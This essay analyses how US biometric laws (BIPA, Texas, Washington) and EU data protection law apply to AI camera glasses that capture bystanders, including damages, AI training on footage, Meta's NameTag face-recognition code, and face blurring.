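Before collecting an identifier, BIPA requires a private entity to tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what purpose and for how long. The entity must also get a written release, which can be signed electronically. For a child, a legal representative must sign. "Private entity" includes individuals, so a wearer who ran face recognition on strangers could personally break the law. BIPA mostly doesn't cover police bodycams, because it excludes government agencies and the contractors working for them.

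Under BIPA, anyone holding identifiers must publish a retention policy and destroy the identifiers once the original purpose is fulfilled or within three years of the person's last interaction with the holder, whichever comes first. The three-year limit is hard to apply to bystanders who never interacted with the company. BIPA also bans selling or otherwise profiting from identifiers, even with the person's consent.

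People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per intentional or reckless one, or for their actual damages if those are higher. They can also recover legal fees.

### Damages for 1,000 bystanders

In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), a case about employees who scanned their fingerprints at work, the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. The legislature changed this in August 2024, so an entity that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, and the person can recover at most once.

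Suppose a company's glasses negligently compute face templates of $n = 1{,}000$ bystanders in Chicago, $k$ times each, and a court awards $d = \$1{,}000$ per violation. The totals are

$$D_{\text{old}} = n \times k \times d \qquad\qquad D_{\text{new}} = n \times d$$

| Templates per bystander | Old counting | New counting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 10 | $10 million | $1 million |
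| 720 | $720 million | $1 million |

The last row assumes an hour of continuous capture at one photo every five seconds, with each bystander in view throughout. If the company acted recklessly, every figure would be five times as high. Sending the templates to a contractor without consent could add one more recovery per person. These amounts are maximums, because the Illinois Supreme Court has described the damages as discretionary.

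The new rule caps what one entity owes one person. If a court decided that the wearers, rather than the company, had collected the templates, a bystander scanned by ten wearers could have ten claims.

In *Clay v. Union Pacific* (2026), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, applied the cap to cases already pending when the legislature adopted it. HRD's *Seventh Circuit limits BIPA damages to one recovery per employee* (2026) says the decision cut billions from employers' potential liability. The judges reasoned that the amendment changed only the remedy, not the standards of liability, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* notes that the judges were predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would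 rule, so the state court could still disagree. The dispute matters less for glasses, since most were sold after the amendment.

Under the new counting method, liability still grows with the number of people, so a million bystanders in Illinois would mean up to $1 billion. Meta has paid $650 million to settle a BIPA suit over face recognition on Facebook and $68.5 million to settle one over Instagram.

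### People who have no account

A company can ask customers for a written release when they sign up, but it has no similar opportunity with bystanders, and a release is a lot to ask of a stranger. Clayton Zellmer's lawsuit against Facebook tested whether this difficulty excuses the company. Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded photos of him, and Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature had processed his face.

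The most useful part of the decision for bystanders is the Ninth Circuit's conclusion that BIPA protects people who aren't customers, even if that makes a feature impractical to offer. The court reasoned that the statute must cover them because it protects "a person's or a customer's" identifiers. The trial judge had thought it would be "patently unreasonable" to make Facebook get consent from total strangers.

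Zellmer still lost, because the judges held that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone and that Facebook's face signatures of non-users could not. A Meta product manager had stated that nobody could reverse-engineer the signatures and that Facebook deleted them almost immediately. Zellmer replied that a signature could predict age and gender. The judges answered that such predictions don't identify a particular person, and noted that the software had once matched him to a woman.

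This second holding is less convincing than the first. The same kind of signature identified Facebook users because Facebook had templates to compare it with. Zellmer's signature contained no less information, but he was anonymous because Facebook had no template of him. Immediate deletion would be a better reason to treat the signatures as harmless, but the court did not decide whether creating a signature that exists for a fraction of a second counts as collecting it.

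The decision also doesn't bind Illinois courts. Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, notes that the Ninth Circuit isn't the leading expert on an Illinois statute, but expects BIPA litigation to slow a lot if other courts follow the decision.

Later rulings are split. In *Delgado v. Meta* (2026), a Facebook user claimed that Meta had collected her voiceprint from audio features. Meta replied that it had only voice recordings and had never used them to identify her. Judge Susan Illston let the case continue because the relevant question was whether Meta could have identified the plaintiff. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* explains that the plaintiff had evidence of account links and matching systems that might connect a voice to a person. Illston declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

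In April 2026 another federal judge dismissed a suit over photos of attendees at Northwestern University events. According to Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026), the plaintiff had not adequately alleged that the photo-sharing platform collected biometric identifiers.

If courts look at whether a company could identify someone, people at the same lunch may have different rights. The friend may have a Facebook account full of labelled photos, which would make it easier to argue that Meta could identify them. The stranger may have nothing online, and under the reasoning in *Zellmer* would have a weaker claim despite having done more to avoid Meta.

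### Texas and Washington

Texas's Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act also covers voiceprints and records of face geometry. A company must inform people and get their consent before capturing an identifier for a commercial purpose, but the consent needn't be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Meta settled with Texas for $1.4 billion in 2024, which Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) describes as the largest privacy settlement any state had obtained from a company at the time.

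The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, adopted in 2025 and in effect since January 2026, made two changes to the state's biometric law. One helps bystanders, because under it a picture on the internet doesn't show that the person in it has consented, unless that person made it public. A wearer therefore can't supply a stranger's consent by posting a video of a café.

The other change, which helps developers much more, exempts identifiers that a company processes or stores to develop or train AI from the biometric law, unless someone uses or deploys the system to uniquely identify a specific individual. If a company later puts identifiers from training to another commercial use, the rules on possession, destruction and penalties apply again. Texas law therefore largely favours the developer when the training is for a general model, such as one that learns to recognise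 soup. The exemption is defensible if the main danger is identification, but it does not protect a stranger who simply objects to helping train the model.

Washington's 2017 biometric law is narrower still. It regulates enrolling an identifier in a database that matches it to a specific individual, and it excludes photographs, video and audio recordings, and data generated from them. Only the attorney general can enforce it.

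Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 may protect bystanders better. It counts biometric data as health data, and its examples include images of a face and voice recordings "from which an identifier template can be extracted". An unblurred picture could fit that description before anyone computes a template. But the data must also identify the person, alone or in combination with other data. Private plaintiffs must also show an injury to their business or property, which a bystander filmed in a café would rarely suffer. How the Act applies to training on footage of bystanders remains untested.

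### Does training collect a biometric identifier?

Suppose a company trains a general vision model on café pictures with unblurred faces, but stores no face templates and names nobody. Someone in the pictures who sued under Illinois law would have to show that training produced a scan of face geometry, that the scan could identify them, and that the company obtained it.

The stranger could begin with how training works. At every step the model converts the picture $x$ into internal numbers,

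$$h = g_\theta(x)$$

and some of those numbers depend on the shape of the stranger's face. Courts don't always insist on a conventional face recognition system either. MediaPost's *Messenger Users Can Proceed With Biometric Privacy Claim Against Meta* reports that a judge refused to dismiss a claim about video effects such as cat whiskers, which have to follow the face but don't need to know whose it is.

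The company would reply that a general model has no step for measuring faces and processes them the same way as other objects. That seems right, because if every calculation on a photo counted as a face scan, compressing the photo for storage would count too, and BIPA's exclusion of photographs would mean very little. IBM, by contrast, deliberately added facial measurements to about a million online photos for a dataset called Diversity in Faces, partly to make face recognition less biased, and general training has no comparable step. Most of a BIPA suit over the dataset survived IBM's first attempt at dismissal, as Biometric Update reported in *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*.

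Whether the internal numbers could identify anyone is partly an empirical question. Developers of face recognition train their software to produce similar numbers for two pictures of the same person. A general model isn't trained to do this but may acquire some of the ability. OpenAI reported in 2021 that CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web, could pick a celebrity's name from a list of a hundred more than half the time. CLIP had presumably learned those names from captions, which strangers' pictures would lack. But a model can match two pictures of the same person without a name.

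Researchers could test this by checking whether $h$ is reliably more similar for two pictures of the same stranger than for pictures of two different people. None of the rulings so far depended on such a test of a general vision model. Under the approach in *Delgado*, a positive result would support the stranger's claim even if the company never used $h$ to identify anyone. The result wouldn't be enough on its own, though, because the statute excludes ordinary photographs, which can also identify people.

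The last obstacle for the stranger is that $h$ exists only for a moment before the program overwrites it. BIPA sets no minimum duration, which favours the stranger. But it also requires companies to state how long they will keep an identifier and to publish a schedule for destroying it, and those duties make little sense for numbers that last milliseconds. *Zellmer* left this issue open.

The plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in Chicago on 4 September 2026 are trying to get around the problem. Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs, two adults and their children, accuse Meta of training its image generators Emu and Muse Image on photos of users and non-users. They argue that the models retained identifying facial information in their parameters. If so, the identifier would last as long as the model. But the plaintiffs would need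 to show that the parameters hold such information about particular people, and even a memorised picture might be closer to a photograph than to a template.

For general training as described here, the stranger would probably lose. The outcome could change if the company used face recognition while preparing the data, for example to find every picture of the same person. It would then have created templates to tell people apart, and deleting them afterwards might not be enough to avoid liability.

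A claim can still fail because BIPA applies only to conduct that takes place primarily in Illinois. In 2022 a federal judge in Seattle relied on this limit to end suits against Microsoft and Amazon, which had downloaded IBM's dataset. A picture taken in a Chicago café has a stronger link to Illinois than those downloads did, but the training may happen in another state.

### Training on voices

The argument is somewhat stronger for speech, because some models are built to imitate a voice or tell speakers apart. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* describes a suit by seven journalists, podcasters and other speakers who say Google extracted voiceprints from thousands of hours of recordings to train its voice models. Google wants the suit dismissed. According to Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, it argues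 that the plaintiffs haven't specified which recordings it used or alleged facts showing that it extracted their voiceprints.

That objection is fair, but it is hard for outsiders to answer because only Google knows what its training programs compute. Bystanders would be worse off than these plaintiffs because they may not know that recordings of them exist.

Conditioning use may create more voiceprints than training does. An assistant that stores who said what over lunch has to tell the voices apart, and it has to recognise a friend's voice the next week to add to the same memory. This happens even if no model is trained on the conversation. Baird Holm's *Evolving AI Claims Alleged Violations of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act* describes a December 2025 suit that makes a related claim about Fireflies.AI, whose assistant joins online meetings.

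### Face recognition code in Meta's app

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that camera glasses with no built-in face recognition could be used to identify strangers. They streamed video from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to Instagram, ran the faces through the search engine PimEyes, and used a language model to extract names from the web pages PimEyes found. They then found home addresses in online directories. They didn't release the code.

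Meta was also working on the idea. Its plans became public in February 2026, and on 13 April more than 70 organisations urged the company to abandon them, according to EPIC (2026). In June, WIRED reported that the glasses' companion app already contained code for an unreleased feature called NameTag. The EFF, an American digital rights group, confirmed this by analysing the app.

NameTag would turn each new face in view into 2,048 numbers and compare them with the templates in a database on the wearer's phone. Tech Newsday's *Meta faces backlash after facial recognition code found in smart glasses app* (2026) adds that the database could receive updates from Meta. Ordinary wearers couldn't use the feature, but the EFF describes how a researcher connected a phone to a computer, manually added a face to the database, and found that the glasses then detected that face when it came into view.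 The code was therefore functional, though this doesn't show that Meta ever ran it on the public.

Meta called the work exploratory. It has said it has made no final decision and isn't building a central face database. According to the EFF, Meta removed the code in its 5 June app update, less than 48 hours after the story became widely known. Meta would not tell WIRED whether the feature might return or what it had done with any data from internal tests.

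The Hamburg data protection authority found signs of a similar feature in the app's local storage, which contained empty tables with names such as "face_group" and "face_to_face_group". Nicolaus reports that the authority considered them the basic structure for a later face recognition function but found no proof that one was running. A feature that developers had prepared but not switched on would be expected to have empty tables, so the German findings are consistent with the American ones. Switching it on would trigger the stricter EU rules for special categories of data.

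If Meta released NameTag, it would be much easier to challenge in Illinois than general AI training. Its templates exist to recognise people, and if it kept strangers' templates, Meta couldn't rely on the immediate deletion that helped the company against Zellmer. In *Meta's AI Glasses Companion App Hides A Complete Face Recognition System*, da Costa reports that reverse engineering suggests the database stored unknown faces permanently.

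Meta's best defence would be that the templates stayed on the wearer's phone. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court held that Apple didn't possess or collect the fingerprint and face data that customers stored on their own devices. Meta's ability to update the database might weaken the comparison with Apple. If the defence succeeded, the wearer could be responsible instead, and would need a written release from everyone the glasses scanned.

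Glasses with face recognition could alert a blind guest when a friend comes in, or remind someone with dementia of a grandchild's name. The friend and the grandchild's parents could quickly sign a release on a phone. But the glasses would still have to compute a face template of every other guest, as do privacy tools that recognise people in order to blur them. Discarding those templates immediately would reduce the risk to strangers, but it might not make the scans legal in Illinois.

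## Responsibility and legal basis under EU data protection law

US wiretap and biometric laws leave most silent pictures of strangers unregulated. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers them because it applies to any information about an identifiable person, even if no one speaks and no software measures a face. According to PPC Land, the Hamburg data protection authority counts bystanders as identifiable if the glasses capture a recognisable face, distinctive clothing or a name badge. It also counts them as identifiable if the wearer discusses them by name with the assistant, so the friend in the café could be protected without appearing in a picture.

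Anyone responsible for processing such data needs a legal basis and normally has to inform the people concerned. Two documents apply these rules to camera glasses. Hamburg's report of 10 September 2026 assesses Meta's glasses, while the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) statement of 13 October 2026 covers smart glasses in general. The EDPB calls its views preliminary, and they don't bind companies or courts. But its members include the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, so companies have good reason to take its views seriously.

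### Does the household exemption cover the wearer?

The GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's purely personal or household activity. Without this household exemption, anyone who photographed a birthday party would need a legal basis for every guest in the picture. Hamburg and the Board interpret the exemption narrowly, relying on three rulings by the EU's Court of Justice.

In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer published details about fellow parishioners on a web page. In *Buivids* (2019), a man filmed officers in a Latvian police station and put the video on YouTube. Neither could use the household exemption, because anybody could see what they had published. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech homeowner published nothing, but after attacks on his house he installed a security camera that also filmed the street. The Court held that monitoring a public space in this way was not a purely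 household activity.

A wearer who posts a café video on a public account is therefore clearly outside the exemption. *Ryneš* is harder to apply to a wearer who posts nothing. Read literally, the ruling might cover every holiday photo with a stranger in it, but the case concerned a homeowner's camera that was fixed in place and ran continuously.

The Board evidently reads the ruling more narrowly, since it considers that the exemption still covers wearers who share a photo only with a friend or relative, or who use the glasses for personal translation in a private context. Asking about a foreign menu is close to translation, but it is unclear whether a café full of strangers is a private context. Continuous capture would be much more like the homeowner's camera and probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption.

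The Hamburg authority is stricter. PPC Land reports that it compares a commuter whose assistant can analyse strangers' faces, clothing or conversations to someone operating a bodycam. It considers the exemption unavailable if other people suffer a foreseeable disadvantage, such as covert recording. Once AI training is switched on, the authority thinks the wearer loses the exemption completely, because the data goes to a global company that uses it for its own purposes.

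That last conclusion seems too hard on wearers. Meta's training setting in Europe is on unless the wearer objects, so a wearer could lose the exemption by overlooking an app setting, even while behaving at the table exactly like someone who had turned it off. Bystanders also don't need this conclusion to get protection from training because, as the Board points out, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for household activities, even when the wearer is exempt.

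### Who is the controller?

Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how personal data are processed, and it carries most of the duties. A company that handles data only on someone else's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties. In American courts, Meta might argue that it is merely the wearer's tool, like a tape recorder. The equivalent argument in Europe would be that Meta is the wearer's processor.

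That argument is hard to sustain because the Board says the provider of the glasses' AI functions may be a controller, notably when it analyses a camera image that includes other people to answer the wearer's question. Meta would therefore probably be a controller as soon as it answered the question about the menu, before any training. A company that trains its own models on the picture is even more clearly a controller, since the wearer hasn't asked for the training.

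Controllers also shouldn't rely on wearers to fulfil their own duties as controllers, such as informing bystanders. In the summary published with the statement, the EDPB says more bluntly that companies cannot transfer their obligations to users. So terms that tell wearers not to upload pictures of certain people, as Meta's do for residents of Illinois and Texas, would not relieve the company of responsibility in the EU.

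Wearers can share that responsibility. Hamburg concludes that when training is on, the wearer and Meta are joint controllers of the training data about third parties. According to PPC Land, the authority relies on three more rulings by the Court of Justice:

- In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the operator of a Facebook page shared responsibility with Facebook for processing visitors' data.
- In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), a community of Jehovah's Witnesses was jointly responsible for notes its members took while preaching from door to door, even if it never saw the notes.
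- In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop had embedded Facebook's "Like" button, which sent visitors' data to Facebook.

Under these rulings, someone can be a joint controller without having access to the data. In *Fashion ID*, however, the shop was responsible only for collecting the data and passing it on, not for what Facebook did with it later. By the same reasoning, the wearer would share responsibility for taking the picture and sending it to Meta, and Meta alone would be responsible for the training. This division seems fairer than Hamburg's, because a wearer has no influence over which pictures Meta selects or which models it trains.

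If the wearer and Meta were joint controllers, the stranger could exercise data protection rights against either of them. This would help because the wearer is sitting at the next table and the stranger may not know that Meta is involved. However, the wearer can't remove a picture from Meta's training set, so in practice the request would still have to go to Meta.

### What must a bystander know, and when?

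Under the GDPR, a controller that collects data directly from a person must inform them at the time of collection. If it gets the data from somewhere else, it does not have to notify each person if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

In 2025, the Court of Justice held that the first rule applies to filming with bodycams worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm. The cameras collected data directly from passengers, even though they hadn't handed over any information, so the Court required notice at the moment of filming.

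Meta could argue that the more lenient rule applies because it gets the café picture from the wearer, much as other developers get pictures from websites. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, accept that developers who copy data from the web may not have to inform everyone individually. The law firm Reed Smith notes that these developers must still publish detailed privacy notices and let people opt out before collection.

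The comparison with web scraping is weak, though. Meta helps to design the camera, runs the assistant and decides which images the assistant needs. This gives it much more control over collection than a developer who finds an existing photo online, and its position is closer to that of the Stockholm transit company. If the Court accepted the comparison with the transit company, Meta could not use the effort of informing bystanders as an excuse for not doing so.

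A general notice on a website wouldn't help the stranger much under either rule. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes the Board's view that privacy notices "do not seem sufficient or appropriate" for people who don't use the glasses. The manufacturer has no relationship with them and no way to contact them. Hamburg thinks valid consent would also require bystanders to understand that their data may go to Meta AI and, if training is on, be used to develop its models.

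### Two possible legal bases for training

The GDPR lists six legal bases, but only consent and legitimate interests are realistic for training on footage of bystanders. A bystander has no contract with Meta, for instance, and no law obliges Meta to train a model.

The Board thinks companies would find it difficult to get valid consent from people with whom they have no relationship. It also says companies relying on consent must get it before collecting data. Prototypes such as SITARA blur everyone and then ask people whether they want their faces restored. That consent could justify the restoration, but the original capture would need another legal basis.

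Hamburg reaches the same conclusion about training because bystanders usually don't know that AI processing is happening. The G7 DPAs also note that getting consent from people in the background can be practically impossible.

A company can rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis without the consent of the person concerned. The company must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the person's interests or rights must not override it.

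The Board doesn't exclude this basis for smart glasses. But while bystanders remain so poorly informed, it thinks a company would find it "particularly difficult" to show that the balance favours AI training or other commercial uses that go beyond the service the wearer requested. One reason is that bystanders wouldn't expect their data to be used this way, especially if they don't know about the recording.

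A company could fairly point out that "particularly difficult" doesn't mean impossible. The Board also refers to the current lack of transparency, so a manufacturer that found a reliable way to inform bystanders would have a better case. These arguments don't help a company that keeps today's glasses and changes only its privacy policy.

Training also has to be compatible with the purpose the company collected the picture for. The G7 DPAs note that improving AI models usually isn't the primary purpose of recordings from smart glasses. If Meta collected the café picture to answer a question and later decided to train on it, it would have to show that the two purposes are sufficiently related. If Meta planned from the start to train on the picture, it could call training an original purpose, but it would then have to tell the stranger about the training when the wearer took the picture.

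### The legitimate interest test in the café

Suppose Meta wants to train a model on the picture of the menu, with the stranger and the child recognisable at the next table.

1. **Interest.** Meta wants the model to identify dishes more accurately. This is a lawful and genuine aim, and the Board has accepted since 2024 that AI development can rely on legitimate interest in some cases. Meta should pass this step.

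2. **Necessity.** The model needs to see the dish and the menu, but it doesn't need the stranger's face. Meta could crop the picture or obscure the people. For web scraping, the Board suggests synthetic data, precise criteria for what to collect, and filters that exclude certain kinds of data. Similar measures would often work here, so training on the unedited picture probably fails. Guiding someone through a crowd is a harder case, though even that may not need recognisable faces.

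3. **Balance.** Even if the unedited picture were necessary, Meta would have to weigh its interest against those of the people in it. One picture will probably do the stranger little harm, and many users may benefit from a better model. On the other side, the stranger didn't supply the picture, doesn't expect the training and can't realistically object in time. Hamburg also emphasises that training is largely irreversible and that a model may later reveal personal data. The child's interests carry particular weight under the GDPR. For recognisable footage, the balance therefore favours the people at the next table.

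Meta could improve its legal position by removing bystanders from footage before upload, giving effective notice and waiting long enough for people to object. Removing them would help most, because it protects even people who never notice the glasses.

Hamburg is also sceptical of uses that involve no training. It thinks the balance will favour bystanders in most everyday situations unless the wearer takes extra steps to alert them. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) summarises the result as a general ban on recording people outside the wearer's close family and friends. Reuter quotes an exception for rare cases of legitimate interest.

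This seems too strict for a single question about a menu if the company promptly deletes the picture. But one can disagree with Hamburg about such questions and still accept its conclusion about training, because there the company keeps the picture for something other than the wearer's immediate need.

### Meta's best precedent

Meta relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis for AI training in Europe, and a German court has accepted this for data other than wearable-camera footage. On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected a consumer association's request for an emergency injunction, finding that Meta had a legitimate interest in training on public Facebook and Instagram posts by registered adult users.

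The Hamburg authority took part in the hearing and later explained why the ruling doesn't extend to glasses. According to PPC Land, it stressed that the Cologne case involved registered users who had deliberately made their posts public. Meta had also run information campaigns and given those users ways to opt out. A bystander has no such relationship with the company, is unlikely to know about the processing, and has no real chance to object before the data reaches Meta.

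This distinction is persuasive but imperfect. A public Instagram photo taken in a café can show strangers who have never used Instagram, so training on public posts presumably involves some bystanders too. Those strangers at least have a chance of finding the photo and asking the person who posted it to take it down, whereas a picture sent straight from the glasses to Meta is never posted where they could find it.

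The Cologne decision also came in emergency proceedings, which don't replace a full trial. A survey reported in August 2025 found that only seven percent of German Meta users wanted the company to use their data for AI training. This result makes it harder to argue that non-users would welcome the practice, although legitimate interest doesn't require majority support.

### "A running camera is not yet a recording"

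Bitkom wants regulators to distinguish between processing a scene and recording it, for glasses and other devices. It notes in its guide that robot vacuums, cars and drones also use cameras to perceive their surroundings. Few people would expect a robot vacuum to ask every visitor for consent before using its camera to avoid them. If the law treated every active sensor as a recording device, it would restrict many useful products that keep no pictures of anyone.

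The GDPR covers capturing and collecting personal data as well as storing it, so camera glasses can fall under it even when a picture of an identifiable person exists for only a second. Whether the picture is kept matters more for the legitimate interest test. A picture that never leaves the device and disappears immediately affects a bystander much less than one in a company's archive, which is a good argument against treating all camera use alike.

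Bitkom's argument doesn't cover training, because the company keeps the pictures for that purpose. The G7 data protection authorities cite an older EU opinion that companies should delete raw sensor data once they have extracted what they need. They add that several jurisdictions forbid keeping data just in case it becomes useful.

Glasses also count as "terminal equipment" under the EU's ePrivacy rules, which generally require consent before a company stores or reads information on a user's device. But the wearer gives that consent, so it isn't a legal basis for processing a bystander's data.

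### Hamburg's exception for visually impaired wearers

Hamburg makes one narrow exception, for wearers with impaired vision, whose interest in finding their way, identifying objects and taking part in social life may outweigh a bystander's interests. PPC Land notes that Hamburg requires a case-by-case assessment and doesn't treat this as a general rule. The authority also takes into account that a cane, guide dog or armband often makes these wearers recognisable.

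The last reason is weaker than the others because a white cane shows that someone can't see well, not that their glasses contain a camera. It would also be odd to give a partially sighted person less protection for not carrying one. The better reason is that these wearers need the information and often can't get it as easily any other way.

Case-by-case assessment also leaves a blind guest unsure whether it is legal to ask the glasses who is sitting nearby. This could affect many people, since Meta donated 15,000 pairs to visually impaired adults in Ireland in July 2026. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by describing typical situations in which they would normally accept the wearer's interest, such as finding a free chair or reading a sign.

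The exception covers the wearer's own needs, which the assistant meets when it answers, so Meta would have to justify training on the same picture separately. Under Hamburg's reasoning, a blind wearer who left the training setting on could also be jointly responsible for the training data. Meta could avoid this by turning training off by default on the donated glasses.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

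On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing these rules as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A new Article 88c would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop AI. The European AI Forum (2026), which speaks for AI start-ups, supports the clarification and says that companies currently lack a clear legal basis for training.

The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes a joint opinion in which the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, replied that the new provision is unnecessary because companies can already rely on legitimate interest in some cases. They were much more worried about a proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. Depending on the final wording, a company might argue that a stranger without an account isn't identifiable to it. A similar argument helped Facebook defeat Clayton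 Zellmer's lawsuit in the United States.

The Commission also proposed an exception for sensitive data that AI developers process incidentally. This could matter for camera glasses because background footage can reveal a guest's religion or illness. The Board and the Supervisor supported the aim but wanted a clearer scope and safeguards throughout the AI system's life.

On 21 October 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its own position. In *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, Soares (2026) reports that the Council also wants to explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a basis for AI training. But it removed the unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed. The existing Article 21 right would apply instead, and a company could in some circumstances continue processing the data despite an objection.

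Under the Commission's text, the friend at lunch, who may know about the glasses, could tell Meta, without giving a reason, to stop using the picture for training. The Council's text would require the friend to explain the objection, and Meta could answer that it had overriding grounds to continue. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that this would reduce people's control over their data.

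The stranger would gain little from either version. An unconditional right to object works much better for a company's users than for people it can't contact. HateAid's managing director, Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, said the first hurdle is knowing that someone filmed you. Even a stranger who found out might have to help Meta find the right picture, possibly by supplying a photo of their own face.

The reform also wouldn't automatically legalise training on café pictures. Because Article 88c refers to the existing basis of legitimate interest, companies would presumably still have to show that the data are necessary and that bystanders' rights don't outweigh their interest. The reform would make it easier to pass the first step of the test, showing a legitimate interest, but Meta's main problems are with the other two. In a close case, though, a court might read the explicit support for AI training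 as a reason to favour the developer.

None of this is law yet, because the Council and the European Parliament still have to agree on a text. According to Soares, five member states, including Germany and France, want the EU to take a common position on smart glasses, partly because they see gaps in the protection of bystanders. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, has acknowledged the need for safeguards but said she is confident in the existing rules.

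### The Dutch case and other proceedings

The most direct European challenge to using recordings for AI training is a court case in Amsterdam. On 26 November 2026, a group of Dutch organisations, including Offlimits and the consumer association Consumentenbond, asked a court to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses. They also want changes to glasses already in use and a ban on training AI with recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares reports that a ruling is expected by 24 December.

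The court could uphold the claim about training even if it allows sales to continue. Meta could keep selling the glasses and answering users' questions while excluding Dutch recordings from its training data. This would restrict Meta less than a sales ban and would address the use for which the company has the weakest legal basis. The short timetable suggests that any decision may be provisional, like the one in Cologne.

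A week before the groups went to court, the Dutch Data Protection Authority recommended that people hold off on buying AI camera glasses for general use. It examined six models, so the advice covers more than Meta's products. The authority also urges venue owners to ban the glasses in their house rules. A café owner could do this without deciding who the controller is or whether training is lawful, although a complete ban would exclude blind guests who rely on the glasses.

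Germany's federation of consumer organisations argues in its lawsuit against Ray-Ban that buyers weren't told that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law. If Hamburg is right about wearers' responsibility, this is a serious omission, because customers could take on legal duties through ordinary use of the product. The lawsuit doesn't directly test whether Meta may train on the footage.

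Meta runs its European services through an Irish company, so the Irish Data Protection Commission normally leads cross-border cases against it under the GDPR. Hamburg's data protection authority can publish findings and press for action, but a decision covering Meta's practice throughout the EU would usually have to come through the Irish authority.

Britain has its own version of the GDPR, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces separately. After the reports from Nairobi, the ICO wrote to Meta to request information, but the letter didn't establish a violation. Under ICO guidance, a company that makes connected devices must tell users if it will use recordings to improve AI models. In the case of the café picture, the wearer would be told, but the company would still have to address the stranger's rights.

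### Approaches outside the EU

The G7 DPAs' compendium shows that other authorities have similar concerns but address them differently. Japan's privacy authority has no special rule for training on footage from glasses, but its guidance on advertising screens covers a similar case. Some of these screens photograph passers-by, estimate their age or gender, and choose an advertisement accordingly. The operator's stated purpose must cover this use, even if the operator deletes the picture immediately. By the same logic, a company couldn't excuse undisclosed training by deleting the original pictures afterwards.

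Japanese courts tend to dismiss complaints about fixed surveillance cameras unless someone installed them to track a particular person. The compendium suggests that courts could treat glasses differently if they combine AI, face recognition and location data, because they can then track people from place to place. Someone harmed by such tracking might win damages or an order to stop recording. This reasoning applies more to continuous recording than to a single photo of something like a menu.

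Canada's privacy commissioner recommends that people choose devices with a physical mute button or a sliding camera cover. A closed cover blocks the camera whatever the company's legal basis. The French authority, CNIL, tells wearers to inform people nearby, switch off recording when they no longer need it, and obtain explicit consent before publishing pictures of others. This is sensible advice, but following it does not give a company permission to train on the pictures.

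In September 2024, the ICO also accepted an assistive augmented reality app for smart glasses into its "sandbox", a free programme that helps organisations use personal data safely. The app reminds people about tasks and objects around the house and helps them remember information. It processes some data locally and sends more demanding work, such as distinguishing people from objects, to the cloud.

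## De-identification, human review and deletion

Once a company has a picture of a bystander, it can alter the picture, limit who sees it, and delete it. These measures can't replace a missing legal basis, but they affect how much harm the picture can do.

### De-identified footage is rarely anonymous

De-identification means removing or altering whatever would let someone recognise a person in the footage, for example by blurring the stranger's face in the café picture. Under the GDPR, footage is anonymous only if nobody can still identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. The regulation doesn't apply to anonymous data.

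Face blurring, which engineers often call "anonymisation", can easily leave a person identifiable. A colleague may recognise them by their coat, and anyone who holds the original can see their face. Consent systems such as SITARA blur everyone but keep an encrypted original for later restoration, so their footage isn't anonymous as long as someone has the key.

### How automatic blurring works

Automatic face blurring usually takes three steps. A detector searches each frame for faces and draws a box around each one. A tracker links the boxes across frames, so the software can cover a face even in frames where the detector missed it. The software then obscures everything inside each box, typically with a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it.

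Meta developed a blurring system called EgoBlur for recordings from Aria, its research glasses. In *EgoBlur* (2023), Raina, Somasundaram and colleagues tested the system on 18,508 frames from these glasses in which people had marked 23,242 faces. The system detected 93.8 percent of the faces in colour footage and 89.9 percent in greyscale. In a separate set of videos from seven countries, it detected 99.8 percent, with hardly any difference by age, gender or skin tone. By contrast, most detectors do worse on children and on people who aren't white, according to *The Visual Experience Dataset* (2024).

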